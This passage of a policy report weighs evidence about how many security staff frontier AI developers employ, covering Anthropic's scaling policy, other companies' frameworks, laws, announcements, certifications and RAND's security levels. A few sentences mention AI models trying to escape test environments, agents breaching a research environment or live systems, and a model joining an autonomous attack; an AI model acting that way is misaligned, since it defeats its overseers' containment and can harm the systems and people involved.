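Version 3 also requires the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose entries Anthropic describes as public goals, not hard commitments. The main security goal is to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027, which could mean two-thirds of the list or nine-tenths. Anthropic leaves some details out of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission.

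The roadmap gives no staffing figures, but its delays offer some evidence about resources. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company planned to finish the first phase of a project on extreme security practices by 15 May 2026. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September because it wanted "the relevant resources" for the broader list of improvements. At the time, Anthropic was already borrowing engineers from its product teams for security work. With ample security specialists, it would have had less need to choose between the two projects.

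The archive also shows that Anthropic's February list of candidate projects included a pilot of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs, and another in which all staff would use models through an interface without direct access to the weights. Anthropic chose two other projects. It may have pursued the rest outside the roadmap, so their absence from it is weak evidence that the company lacked the people for them.

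### Other developers' frameworks

Six other American companies have published frameworks. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, and the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so newer editions may differ. None of the six editions appears to set a security budget or the share of staff who work on security.

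| Developer | When the promise applies | Security promise | Main kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before release of a model with "High" capability; also during development at "Critical" | Controls such as layered defences, access limits and monitoring | Control |
| Google DeepMind | When a model reaches a critical capability level | Protection roughly matching SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the capability | Outcome |
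| Meta | When a model reaches "high" or "critical" risk | Access for a small group, with protection against hacking and theft | Control |
| Microsoft | When a model reaches "high" or "critical" risk | At high risk, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders; stronger protection at critical risk | Outcome |
| Amazon | Before release of a model above a critical capability threshold | Safeguards against theft of the weights, drawing on Amazon's existing practices | Control |
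| xAI | At all times | Protection against theft by a motivated non-state attacker | Outcome |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with an outside standard because it uses that standard's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Protecting weights at SL4 would presumably take a much larger team than at SL2, so the number of staff Google needs depends on its own judgement of what a model can do.

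Meta's framework is the most flexible. At its highest risk level, Meta promises security only as far as it is technically feasible and commercially practicable, so cost is an accepted reason to do less. Microsoft comes closest to mentioning resources. It acknowledges that securing the most dangerous models will need further investment, but does not say how much or by whom.

A staff share would also be harder to define at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They have central security departments, so a promise to put 5% of employees on security could mean 5% of the AI laboratory or 5% of the whole company.

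### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised copying or changes by insiders and outsiders. The law does not set a level of security, a share of staff or a budget, and it allows companies to remove trade secrets and details whose publication would weaken their security.

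Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, along with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the office might never hear of a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service.

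The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must define which attackers they intend to withstand and adopt measures to match. They also agree that management will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing, to the people responsible for managing serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code and xAI signed only this chapter, while Meta declined. All seven had made a similar promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which call for "sufficient resources". Neither document gives amounts.

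Signatories send their full frameworks and their reports on individual models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the rules. They publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can request documents and information, and fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers.

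The Commission could send a developer a request for information asking how many people protect its model weights. The reply would be better evidence than a job advertisement or an outside estimate, because the developer could be punished for a false answer. But the Commission must protect confidential business information and does not have to publish the reply. News of a request does not show that the company has a weakness or employs too few people.

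Anthropic handles these legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. The law may therefore not require Anthropic to follow the policy that once contained the 5 to 10% figure.

### From promised controls to a minimum staff

If a developer promises certain controls, it must employ enough people to run them, which suggests a way to estimate the smallest possible security team. Anthropic's list of planned ASL-3 controls from October 2024 is detailed enough to try this, although the company called the list "non-binding". Anthropic planned to have:

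- an in-house team with expertise in advanced attackers, insider risk, incident response and secure design;
- manual monitoring of access to model weights;
- a review by the security team of every infrastructure change.

Suppose the company needs one specialist in each of the four areas and one analyst on duty at all times, which takes 4.2 people. Suppose also that it makes 200 infrastructure changes a week and that each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews take about 67 hours, or 1.7 people. The total is:

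4 + 4.2 + 1.7 = 9.9 people

At a company of 1,000 employees, this minimum is 1% of staff, or 10 people. Anthropic's range would give 50 to 100. The figures for the reviews are invented, but tripling them would add only three or four people.

The gap is so large because the calculation counts the people who operate the controls but not those who build and repair them or extend them to new systems. Some controls also need hardly any security staff once they exist. For example, the second person who approves access to the weights can be a colleague who is not counted as security staff. AI agents could lower the minimum further by taking over reviews and monitoring.

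Even this low minimum assumes that the company keeps its published commitments. Nobody can work out how many people a promise as vague as "noteworthy security controls" requires. Companies can also revise their promises, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its definition of insiders and postponed a research project.

Without an audit, a control may also fail to cover everything it should. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The filters prevent misuse and do not protect weights, but a security control could have the same kind of gap. Anthropic disclosed the filter gap itself, but only after about eleven months.

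Version 3 provides for two kinds of outside review, and neither has to establish whether the security team is large enough. About once a year, Anthropic will pay a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review will not cover "substantive outcomes". An outside expert must examine a risk report only if it covers highly capable models and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

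### The cost of breaking a promise

A company that breaks a published promise can face fines or lawsuits, so a developer is less likely to promise controls it lacks the staff to run. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its framework or making misleading statements about its compliance. That is about the yearly cost of one security engineer under the assumption used earlier for Anthropic. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on its revenue of $35 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Anthropic now also has public shareholders, who could sue over misleading statements about its security.

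Changing its policy also damaged Anthropic's reputation. In the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, a commenter recalls Anthropic employees describing the original policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new roadmap contains "public goals" rather than commitments. Anthropic accepted this criticism and changed the policy anyway. The damage was evidently bearable, since the company sold shares to the public nine months later.

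Promises may still affect staffing from inside the company. Anthropic says its original policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, and it reported the 8% share while preparing for ASL-3. That is reasonable evidence that a specific commitment with consequences can lead a company to put more people on security, though not of how many.

The same legal risks discourage companies from publishing numbers. A developer that promised 5% and had 4% could face a penalty or a lawsuit. The law doesn't require a figure, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving it out. Anthropic dropped its range less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the law was the reason, because the company rewrote the whole policy and gave other reasons for doing so.

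## What do senior appointments and security announcements show?

Companies announce security appointments and programmes far more often than they publish figures on security staff or spending, and few of these announcements reveal the size of a team or budget. An announcement is better evidence if the company had to give something up to make it, if outsiders can check it, and if a company with weak security would have found it harder to make. The last condition matters most, because an announcement that any company could make just as easily doesn't help distinguish strong security from weak security.

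| Announcement | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check | As easy for a company with weak security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI puts a retired general on its board (2024) | Small | That he joined | Yes |
| OpenAI hires a CISO (2024) | Moderate | That he joined, and his record | Nearly |
| Anthropic plans to sweep its offices for hidden devices (2024) | Small | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Anthropic sets up restricted computing clusters (2026) | Probably large | Almost nothing | Easy to announce, hard to build |
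| Anthropic fixes 18,000 security issues (2026) | Unclear | Almost nothing | Yes, since it would have more to fix |
| OpenAI plans a security sprint with an outside partner (2026) | Unclear | That the partner is taking part | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its bug bounties (2026) | Depends on the flaws people find | The published rewards | No, it would probably have to pay more |
| Anthropic sets stricter rules for outside testers (2026) | Small | The testers know the rules | Yes, but testers would notice if it ignored them |

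### Appointments

In June 2024 Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined OpenAI's board. He had directed the National Security Agency until that February and was the longest-serving head of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. OpenAI (2024) announced that he would also join the board's Safety and Security Committee. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board* reports that OpenAI had created the committee a month earlier, after it disbanded its "superalignment" team amid criticism of its priorities. Altman was then one of the committee's leaders, and left it a few months later.

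A board member with Nakasone's background can ask hard questions about a company's defences, but he is not security staff under any definition, and his appointment commits the company to no budget. A company facing criticism also has more reason than others to make such an appointment. The headline of an Associated Press report in Fortune, *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024), is apt because the appointment most clearly added credibility.

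Hiring a CISO is somewhat better evidence, because a CISO runs defences instead of overseeing them. Later in 2024 Dane Stuckey became OpenAI's CISO after more than ten years in senior security roles at the data analytics firm Palantir, over six of them as its CISO. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reports that he expected to work alongside Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security. An experienced executive has a reputation to lose and can ask about staff and money before accepting. But companies also hire CISOs because their defences are poor, so the hire alone does not show whether a company's defences are good.

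How much a CISO can do depends on whom they report to. One who reports to the chief executive can object directly to a product launch, while one who reports to the head of engineering may have to persuade the person whose launch is at stake. Titles also go out of date. Reuters reported that by August 2026 a product executive, Thibault Sottiaux, was in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems.

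Some appointments that sound like security hires have little to do with protecting the company. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Ex-Army Secretary for Cybersecurity Counsel* (2026) says the company hired him "to help its cybersecurity efforts", but OpenAI says he will advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, particularly among US allies, and help its teams understand what national security institutions need. That work is closer to policy and customer relations than to defending OpenAI's servers, so he doesn't belong in counts of security staff.

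OpenAI has also advertised in San Francisco for someone to build its cybersecurity "go-to-market" organisation, with tasks that include establishing "executive credibility in the market". Like the sales executive OpenAI hired from SpaceX in October, that person would work closely with the security department but not be part of it.

### Anthropic's offices and clusters

Anthropic's safety framework of October 2024 included plans to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices, set up an executive risk council and build an in-house security team. According to NBC DFW, the company confirmed in March 2025 that it had built out the council and the team. The article does not report a similar confirmation for the sweeps.

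Anthropic already had a security team before October 2024, as it had described that team's work five months earlier. The plan probably referred to the team of specialists listed in the framework. Press coverage also made the measures look newer than they were, and NBC DFW corrected an earlier version that presented some of the October policies as new in March. Someone counting press reports could have recorded the same programme twice.

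Sweeping an office for hidden microphones is cheap compared with almost anything a frontier developer does to protect its computers. The threat is real, because a microphone could pick up algorithmic secrets, but a company with poor network security could just as easily pay for sweeps.

The restricted computing clusters that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 are a much more demanding measure. The company uses them to train and run its most sensitive models, and Mathur reports that it plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect algorithmic secrets. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* describes the aim as making the company's model designs harder to steal. If the restrictions are real, much of the burden falls on researchers, who lose time whenever they need data or tools from outside the cluster.

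The accounts of the announcement do not define "highly restricted". The phrase could mean a cluster that 20 people can enter and that has no internet connection, or one that 500 people can reach through an ordinary login with an extra check. The two would stop very different attackers. But Anthropic has more reason to be accurate now than in 2024, because eleven days before the announcement it gained public shareholders, who could sue.

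According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), Amodei wants auditors to check such claims by using simulated cyberattacks to determine how well AI developers protect their weights. A simulated attack directly tests whether attackers can break in, which a description of a cluster cannot do. The result would still depend on the attackers' skill and budget, and a team's failure to break in over two weeks would not show that a state would fail over two years.

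Deutscher also reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has delayed work on its next flagship model. Delays are among the most expensive things a developer can announce, so they are good evidence that its managers take a risk seriously, but not that its security is strong, because a company with weak defences would need the extra time more.

### What can 18,000 fixed issues mean?

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number could reflect heavy investment in security, a large past shortfall, or AI tools that find flaws people used to miss.

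Anthropic favours the last explanation. In a passage quoted in the Birchtree blog post *AI thinks different*, Amodei acknowledges that the number may make the company sound "unusually insecure before", but calls it "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry". The blogger agrees, and says the total is far below the highest he has seen from companies that used Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software flaws. He doesn't name those companies or give their figures.

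There is good evidence that better models greatly increase the number of flaws a company finds. CyberScoop reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. The two versions do not differ enough to explain much of the increase, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Searches of small systems also find many flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that an OpenAI tool found 13 security issues on Brockman's personal website in about 15 minutes.

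It is harder to test whether Anthropic's total is typical for a company of its kind. The available comparisons cover different systems:

| Who searched | What they searched | Issues found | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | Its own internal systems | More than 18,000 | Not stated |
| Anthropic | More than 1,000 open-source projects | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Its critical systems | 2,000 | 400 |
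| Mozilla | Firefox 150 | 271 | Not stated |

The open-source figures come from *Anthropic*, a Help Net Security article on the Mythos findings, and the Cloudflare figures come from TechRadar. Anthropic's internal total is nine times Cloudflare's. But Cloudflare had used Mythos for less than two months and counted only critical systems, while Anthropic may have searched everything it runs over a longer period. To judge fairly whether Anthropic was worse than its peers, we would need the number of issues per million lines of code.

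The severity of the issues matters more than their number. About 20% of Cloudflare's bugs and about 27% of the issues in the open-source projects were serious, meaning high or critical. If the share was similar for Anthropic's internal issues, between 3,600 and 4,850 of them were serious. Some would have been false alarms, although Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of the serious open-source findings and confirmed more than 90%. The share may also have been different for the internal issues, since "security issues" can include excessive permissions and wrong settings as well as bugs in code.

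Anthropic's security may have fallen short in the past even if better tools explain why the flaws were found. Attackers could have used the old flaws on the list before the tools found them. Brockman makes the same point about the whole industry when he writes that "the tech debt of every company masks significant flaws" (tech debt is old or hasty work that engineers have put off repairing). Amodei's explanation therefore answers the charge that Anthropic was worse than other companies, but does not settle whether it was secure enough. Some flaws may also have been new, because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

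The number of fixes is poor evidence of investment because the work behind 18,000 fixes depends almost entirely on how long a person spent on each one. If an engineer spent a full day on each, the total would be 144,000 hours, or 72 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. If an AI agent wrote the fixes and a person spent ten minutes checking each one, the total would be 3,000 hours, or 1.5 person-years. Anthropic probably came closer to the lower figure for routine issues. Its account of how it secures its software says that one automated review of new projects saved most of its application security team's time. The company now lets teams approve their own projects when Claude rates the risk low enough.

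The evidence most strongly supports better tools as the explanation, together with a shortfall that most large software companies probably shared. Anthropic could narrow the possible explanations by publishing how many of the issues were severe, how long they had existed and how many others it had found but not yet fixed. However, it has a commercial interest in reporting large totals because it sells the models that find the flaws.

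### OpenAI's sprints and bug bounties

OpenAI's next security sprint will be a little easier to verify because Cathedral is involved, so a second company will know whether it took place. OpenAI quotes Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, as saying the company "is setting an important example", but he has a business relationship to protect. A result, such as the number of ways Cathedral found to break in, would be much better evidence than the partnership. OpenAI had published no results when it made the announcement, according to Volný's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026), a Czech news report.

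Volný reports that a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part in the previous sprint, where they also used Codex to investigate suspected flaws and reproduce them in isolation. The quarter of "production engineers" in the Reuters report is probably the same group. If so, and if the total number of participants was close to OpenAI's stated minimum of 250, the company had at most about 1,000 product engineers.

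On 2 November 2026, the day it announced the next sprint, OpenAI also raised its bug bounties, the rewards it pays outside researchers who report flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) gives these ceilings:

- up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, Codex or the interface for developers;
- up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding;
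- up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding with all bonuses.

The $100,000 limit was already in place, so the higher maximum comes entirely from bonuses for good reports and loyal researchers. Ordinary rewards changed more, with the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupling on average. According to Volný, OpenAI's hypothetical worked examples include $51,577 for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click, and $171,925 for one that exposes other people's conversations.

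The maximum reward does not show how much OpenAI actually pays out, and even generous payouts would be small next to a security department's wages. If OpenAI paid the full $172,000 ten times a year, it would spend $1.72 million, less than the cost of two security engineers at an assumed $1 million each. Another 200 rewards of $30,000 would add $6 million.

Bounties pass the third test better than most announcements, because promising high rewards would be expensive for a company whose products had many easily found flaws. OpenAI limits that risk, since it decides how severe a flaw is and can change the rates. Bounties for product flaws are also weak evidence of how well a company protects its weights from a bribed employee or a state.

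### Outsiders who can check

Rules that a company imposes on others are easier to verify than its internal controls, because the others would know if it did not enforce them. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that, after its summer incidents, Anthropic set rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They must use isolated environments without internet access by default, confirm the isolation before every test and monitor the model continuously.

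Anthropic says in its August post that it deployed an internal system that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment, blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. That description is specific enough for an outsider with access to test, unlike a claim that a company "takes security seriously".

Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, could do such tests. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to using them, and it has begun working with some. OpenAI has made the same commitment. Amodei argues for them on the grounds that Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this concession with approval in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

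The arrangement has a weakness, because an evaluator who can see everything can also leak it, which gives a developer that guards its secrets a reason to limit what evaluators see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly because the developers have intellectual property to hide. He also doubts that outside tests will have "teeth". An evaluator could still learn the size of the security department from a staff list, without seeing model weights or code.

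## What do certifications and government authorisations show?

Certifications and government authorisations are better evidence than announcements, because an outside assessor examined the company's controls and could have refused to approve them. But most cover one product rather than the whole company, and the developer decides much of what the assessor examines. A developer needs only a small security staff to obtain them, and they may provide no evidence about the research systems where it trains its models.

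### What each scheme tests

In a SOC 2 report, independent accountants assess a service provider's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report describes the controls on one date, while a Type II report covers how well they worked over several months. ISO 27001, an international standard, requires a company to identify its information security risks, choose controls to match and review both regularly. ISO 42001 applies a similar method to AI systems, but much of it concerns risks such as unfair or unsafe outputs, which safety staff mostly handle.

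The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's scheme for assessing cloud services that federal agencies use. The Defense Department adds its own impact levels (IL), which depend on how sensitive the data is. IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and IL6 covers information classified up to Secret.

| Scheme | What it tests | Who tests | Period | Systems covered |
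|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the company's controls worked | An accounting firm | Usually 3 to 12 months | The service that the company describes |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages security risks | A certification body | Three years, with yearly checks | The activities named in the certificate's scope |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages AI risks | A certification body | Three years, with yearly checks | The AI activities named in the certificate's scope |
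| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service protects federal data | An independent assessor, before a government review | Yearly, with reports in between | The service and anything likely to affect federal data in it |
| Defense Department impact levels | Whether a cloud service can hold military data | The Defense Department, building on FedRAMP | Continuing review | The cloud service |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" to distinguish it from an agency's own decision to use a service. The old Low, Moderate and High levels are now Classes B, C and D, and Class A is a new entry level below them. Companies and officials still use both sets of terms.

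Under the older FedRAMP route, Rev5, a company documents how it meets a set of security controls. The High level has more than 400, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. The faster 20x route, launched in March 2025, relies more on measurements called Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists one for continually reviewing whether the company's security training works, both for all employees and for people in high-risk roles.

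FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated checks of each indicator and six months of past results for Class C on the 20x route. Class D requires four checks and 18 months of results. A new applicant without that history can still qualify if it has the measuring systems in place. FedRAMP also advises assessors to speak with the company's engineers and then test their explanations. These demanding assessments test how well controls work but don't measure how many people run them.

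### What the developers hold

The table shows government authorisations as they stood in autumn 2026, except for Meta's, which dates from June 2025.

| Developer | Product | Level | Status | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | FedRAMP 20x pilot, Class C (Moderate) | Announced 27 April 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Claude for Government | FedRAMP High | In force | Palantir |
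| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | FedRAMP Moderate, through 20x | In process | None yet |
| Anthropic | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 and IL6, depending on the region | In force | Amazon |
| Anthropic | Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI | FedRAMP High | In force | Google |
| Google | Gemini for Government | FedRAMP 20x, Class B (Low) | Certified 21 January 2026 | Google |
| Google | Gemini for Government, in a restricted configuration | FedRAMP High and IL4 | Guidance reviewed 24 September 2026 | Google |
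| Meta | Llama in Amazon's government cloud | FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 | Announced June 2025 | Amazon |
| xAI | Grok for Government | FedRAMP High | Sought since April 2026 | None yet |

The Anthropic entries come from *Claude for government*, where Anthropic also offers customers SOC 2 Type II reports and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, advertises SOC 2 Type 2 compliance for xAI's Grok Enterprise, though a sales brochure is weaker evidence than the accountants' report. Large business customers often ask for these documents, so OpenAI, Google and Meta very probably have them for some products too, and holding one does little to set a developer apart.

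Google has several approvals for overlapping products. The Class B date comes from *Gemini for Government* in the FedRAMP marketplace, the program's public list of services. Google Cloud says this certification is for information the government could release to the public. For more sensitive data, Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* describes a configuration that meets FedRAMP High and IL4. Steven Hin, a product manager at Google, writes that the Gemini app and the Gemini features in Google's office software also have FedRAMP High. All of these approvals cover services that Google sells to customers, not Google DeepMind's research systems.

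xAI's bid has the US Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. A marketplace entry that appears to be xAI's, in FedRAMP's records, shows that the process began on 10 April 2026 and had produced no authorisation by late November.

### Authorisations that belong to someone else

Four of the nine entries in the table belong to a company that hosts the developer's model. In June 2025 Amazon's cloud business obtained approval to offer Claude and Llama to agencies with sensitive data, according to Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025). The assessors had to assess Amazon's cloud but did not need to inspect Meta's offices, because Meta had published Llama's weights and Amazon could run the model without using Meta's systems.

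Anthropic says AI models are "software components, not cloud services", so FedRAMP applies to the platforms that run them. Its Claude for Government app runs inside Palantir's authorised environment, and the marketplace lists it under Palantir's name. Google Cloud describes Palantir's programme as a way to streamline accreditation for software companies, with Anthropic as its first user. Anthropic may therefore have reached FedRAMP High with much less of its own labour than OpenAI would need to reach the same level alone, so these levels are a poor basis for ranking the two companies' security.

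The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic also shows that an impact level applies to the hosting environment. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude in defence contracts. One federal court has since ruled a designation unlawful, while another upheld a separate one. Anthropic still lists Claude in Amazon Bedrock as approved for IL5. That approval is compatible with a designation because it covers Amazon's environment, while the designation concerns Anthropic as a supplier.

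### What is outside the boundary

The main weakness of these schemes is their scope. In its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), FedRAMP tells companies to include in the assessment everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each company applies this rule itself and documents the result. One purpose of the rule is to keep the assessment narrow enough to avoid unnecessary reviews.

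The servers that answer an agency's questions handle federal data, so the copy of the model weights on those servers is inside the FedRAMP boundary. It is less clear whether the boundary should include the cluster where the company trained the model. Someone who secretly altered the model there could corrupt the answers that agencies receive, which is an argument for including it. But a spy could copy an unreleased model from the same cluster without affecting any federal data. FedRAMP exists to protect the customer's data and mostly does not address theft of the developer's own secrets.

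A developer may keep copies of the same weights on its government service, its commercial service and its research network, and an authorisation for the government service may cover only the copy on that service.

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 leave even more to the company, which writes the description of the system or the scope of the certificate. The scope is the first thing to read, because an ISO 27001 certificate for "all research and product systems" would be much better evidence about weights than one for a chat product. Unlike RAND's Security Levels, these schemes do not specify an attacker. FedRAMP High is for data whose loss would do severe harm, but authorisation at that level does not show that the service could withstand the intelligence agencies described in SL4.

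Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models through its authorised government service, weeks after one of them had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. The authorisation did not have to change because it covers the service that agencies use, and not necessarily the environments where OpenAI tests its models.

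A certificate for one product is also some evidence about security in the rest of the company. The same people probably manage employee accounts, laptops and security training for both the certified product and the research teams. If an assessor found that those controls work for the product, they may well work for the research teams too. This evidence is weakest for controls that only research systems need, such as limits on copying a training run.

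### Staff and cost

Certified companies need people to collect evidence, repair flaws, report incidents and answer assessors. FedRAMP also requires a fresh independent assessment every year, so some of the work never ends. But the minimum staff is small. Suppose a company must satisfy 50 indicators, with two automated checks for each, and an engineer needs three days to build one check:

50 × 2 × 3 = 300 working days

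That is about 1.3 person-years at 230 working days a year. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out maintenance and any repairs needed to pass. Tripling it would still give only about four person-years.

A company can use the same evidence for more than one certificate, so it does not need a separate team for each. FedRAMP accepts a recent SOC 2 Type II report as the basis for a Class A application, though it warns applicants that "just saying 'see SOC 2 report' is not particularly helpful". Companies can also hire outside firms to prepare their documents. Compliance staff, who are not included in the narrow count, do much of the remaining work.

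The time an authorisation takes is only a rough guide to the labour involved, because it doesn't show how many people worked on it. FedScoop cites an estimate by the accounting firm Schellman that FedRAMP High could take a couple of years. Schellman sells these assessments, so it knows the process but has a commercial interest in it. Companies also pay the assessor's fees, which are evidence of some security spending but not of how much goes on protecting model weights.

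### One certificate: OpenAI's FedRAMP authorisation

OpenAI's authorisation is the most informative example because the company holds it directly. In its April announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Security and Engineering teams had put the indicators in place, collected evidence and worked through several rounds of review. This shows that OpenAI had enough specialists for the work and that people outside the security department helped. The announcement does not include the number of people involved, the time they spent or the cost.

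The dates give a rough limit on the work involved. FedRAMP began giving AI services priority in August 2025 and put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its list. FedRAMP's records include a marketplace entry, apparently OpenAI's, that dates the certification to 9 January 2026, more than three months before the announcement. The main work may therefore have taken between five and eight months, unless OpenAI had started earlier. Three people working full time for five months would be 1.25 person-years, and thirty people working for eight months would be 20. At an assumed $1 million per person-year, even the larger effort would have cost $20 million, or about 0.06% of OpenAI's costs in 2025.

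Neither figure shows the size of the security team. A department of 50 or 500 could have lent ten people to the project. Much smaller companies have passed through the same programme. FedRAMP's marketplace lists 20x services from firms such as Paramify, which makes compliance software.

OpenAI's certificate also had conditions that made it easier to get. FedRAMP offered prioritised companies extra help before and after they applied. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* still counted OpenAI's certification as a pilot in November 2026, when the search company Perplexity became the first to meet the final Class C rules. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that 26 companies received limited pilot certifications and that the final rules demand more assurance.

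OpenAI's certified product is also separate from the one most customers use. According to *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, it has fewer features than the commercial version, and its version of ChatGPT supports only the basic chat mode. Outsiders can't tell from its certification who watches the research clusters at night, how many people can copy the weights or whether a bribed employee would get caught.

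Federal agencies can find out more because OpenAI gives them the boundary of the assessed service and the supporting evidence. An official could check whether any research systems are inside that boundary. The pilot certificate should become better evidence in 2027, when FedRAMP's final rules begin to apply to services that are already certified.

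## What have outside researchers estimated?

Outside researchers have mostly estimated what good security would require, and much less often what developers have in place. The best-known staffing estimate, from RAND's 2024 report on model weights, is that SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of employees, whichever is larger, and that SL4 requires at least about 100 people. Two published judgments, neither based on an inspection, put the leading developers' 2024 security at SL2 or between SL2 and SL3.

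### How RAND built its requirements

RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights, such as bribing an employee, exploiting out-of-date software and breaking into a data centre, and looked for real cases of each. They then asked experts how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method in a single operation against a hypothetical average technology company with only common defences. The experts answered on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (a chance above 80%).

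The researchers used these scores to help decide which defences belong at each level. Bribery, for example, scored 4 for the criminals, industrial spies and insiders whom SL3 should stop, so defences against it belong at SL3. Planting a spy among job applicants scored 1 for those attackers and 3 for intelligence agencies in their standard operations, so defences against it start at SL4. The researchers then revised the lists through several rounds of consultation. The lists are organised expert opinion, and RAND offers them "for informational purposes only", not as a standard.

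Much of that opinion came from people with inside knowledge, as 18 of the 32 people RAND interviewed worked or had worked at a frontier company. They were eight senior security staff, six other senior employees and four independent experts who had previously worked at one. But the published interview questions were about threats and defences in general, and the report does not rate any company.

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies its co-author Dan Lahav as chief executive of the AI security firm Irregular. A security firm benefits if developers adopt demanding standards, which is a reason to check the report's requirements against other evidence, but not to dismiss them.

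### How many people each level needs

| Level | Size of security team | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | May be one person | Can handle a simple breach |
| SL2 | A team on call at all hours, in-house or external | Can respond to breaches |
| SL3 | At least 24 people or 5% of employees, whichever is larger | At least one person who has worked against, or as, a state-level attacker |
| SL4 | About 100 people or more | At least ten people with that experience, and experts who can find unknown flaws in widely used software |
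| SL5 | No figure | A dedicated team that searches for unknown flaws |

If *N* is the number of employees, the SL3 rule is:

security team = the larger of 24 and 0.05 × *N*

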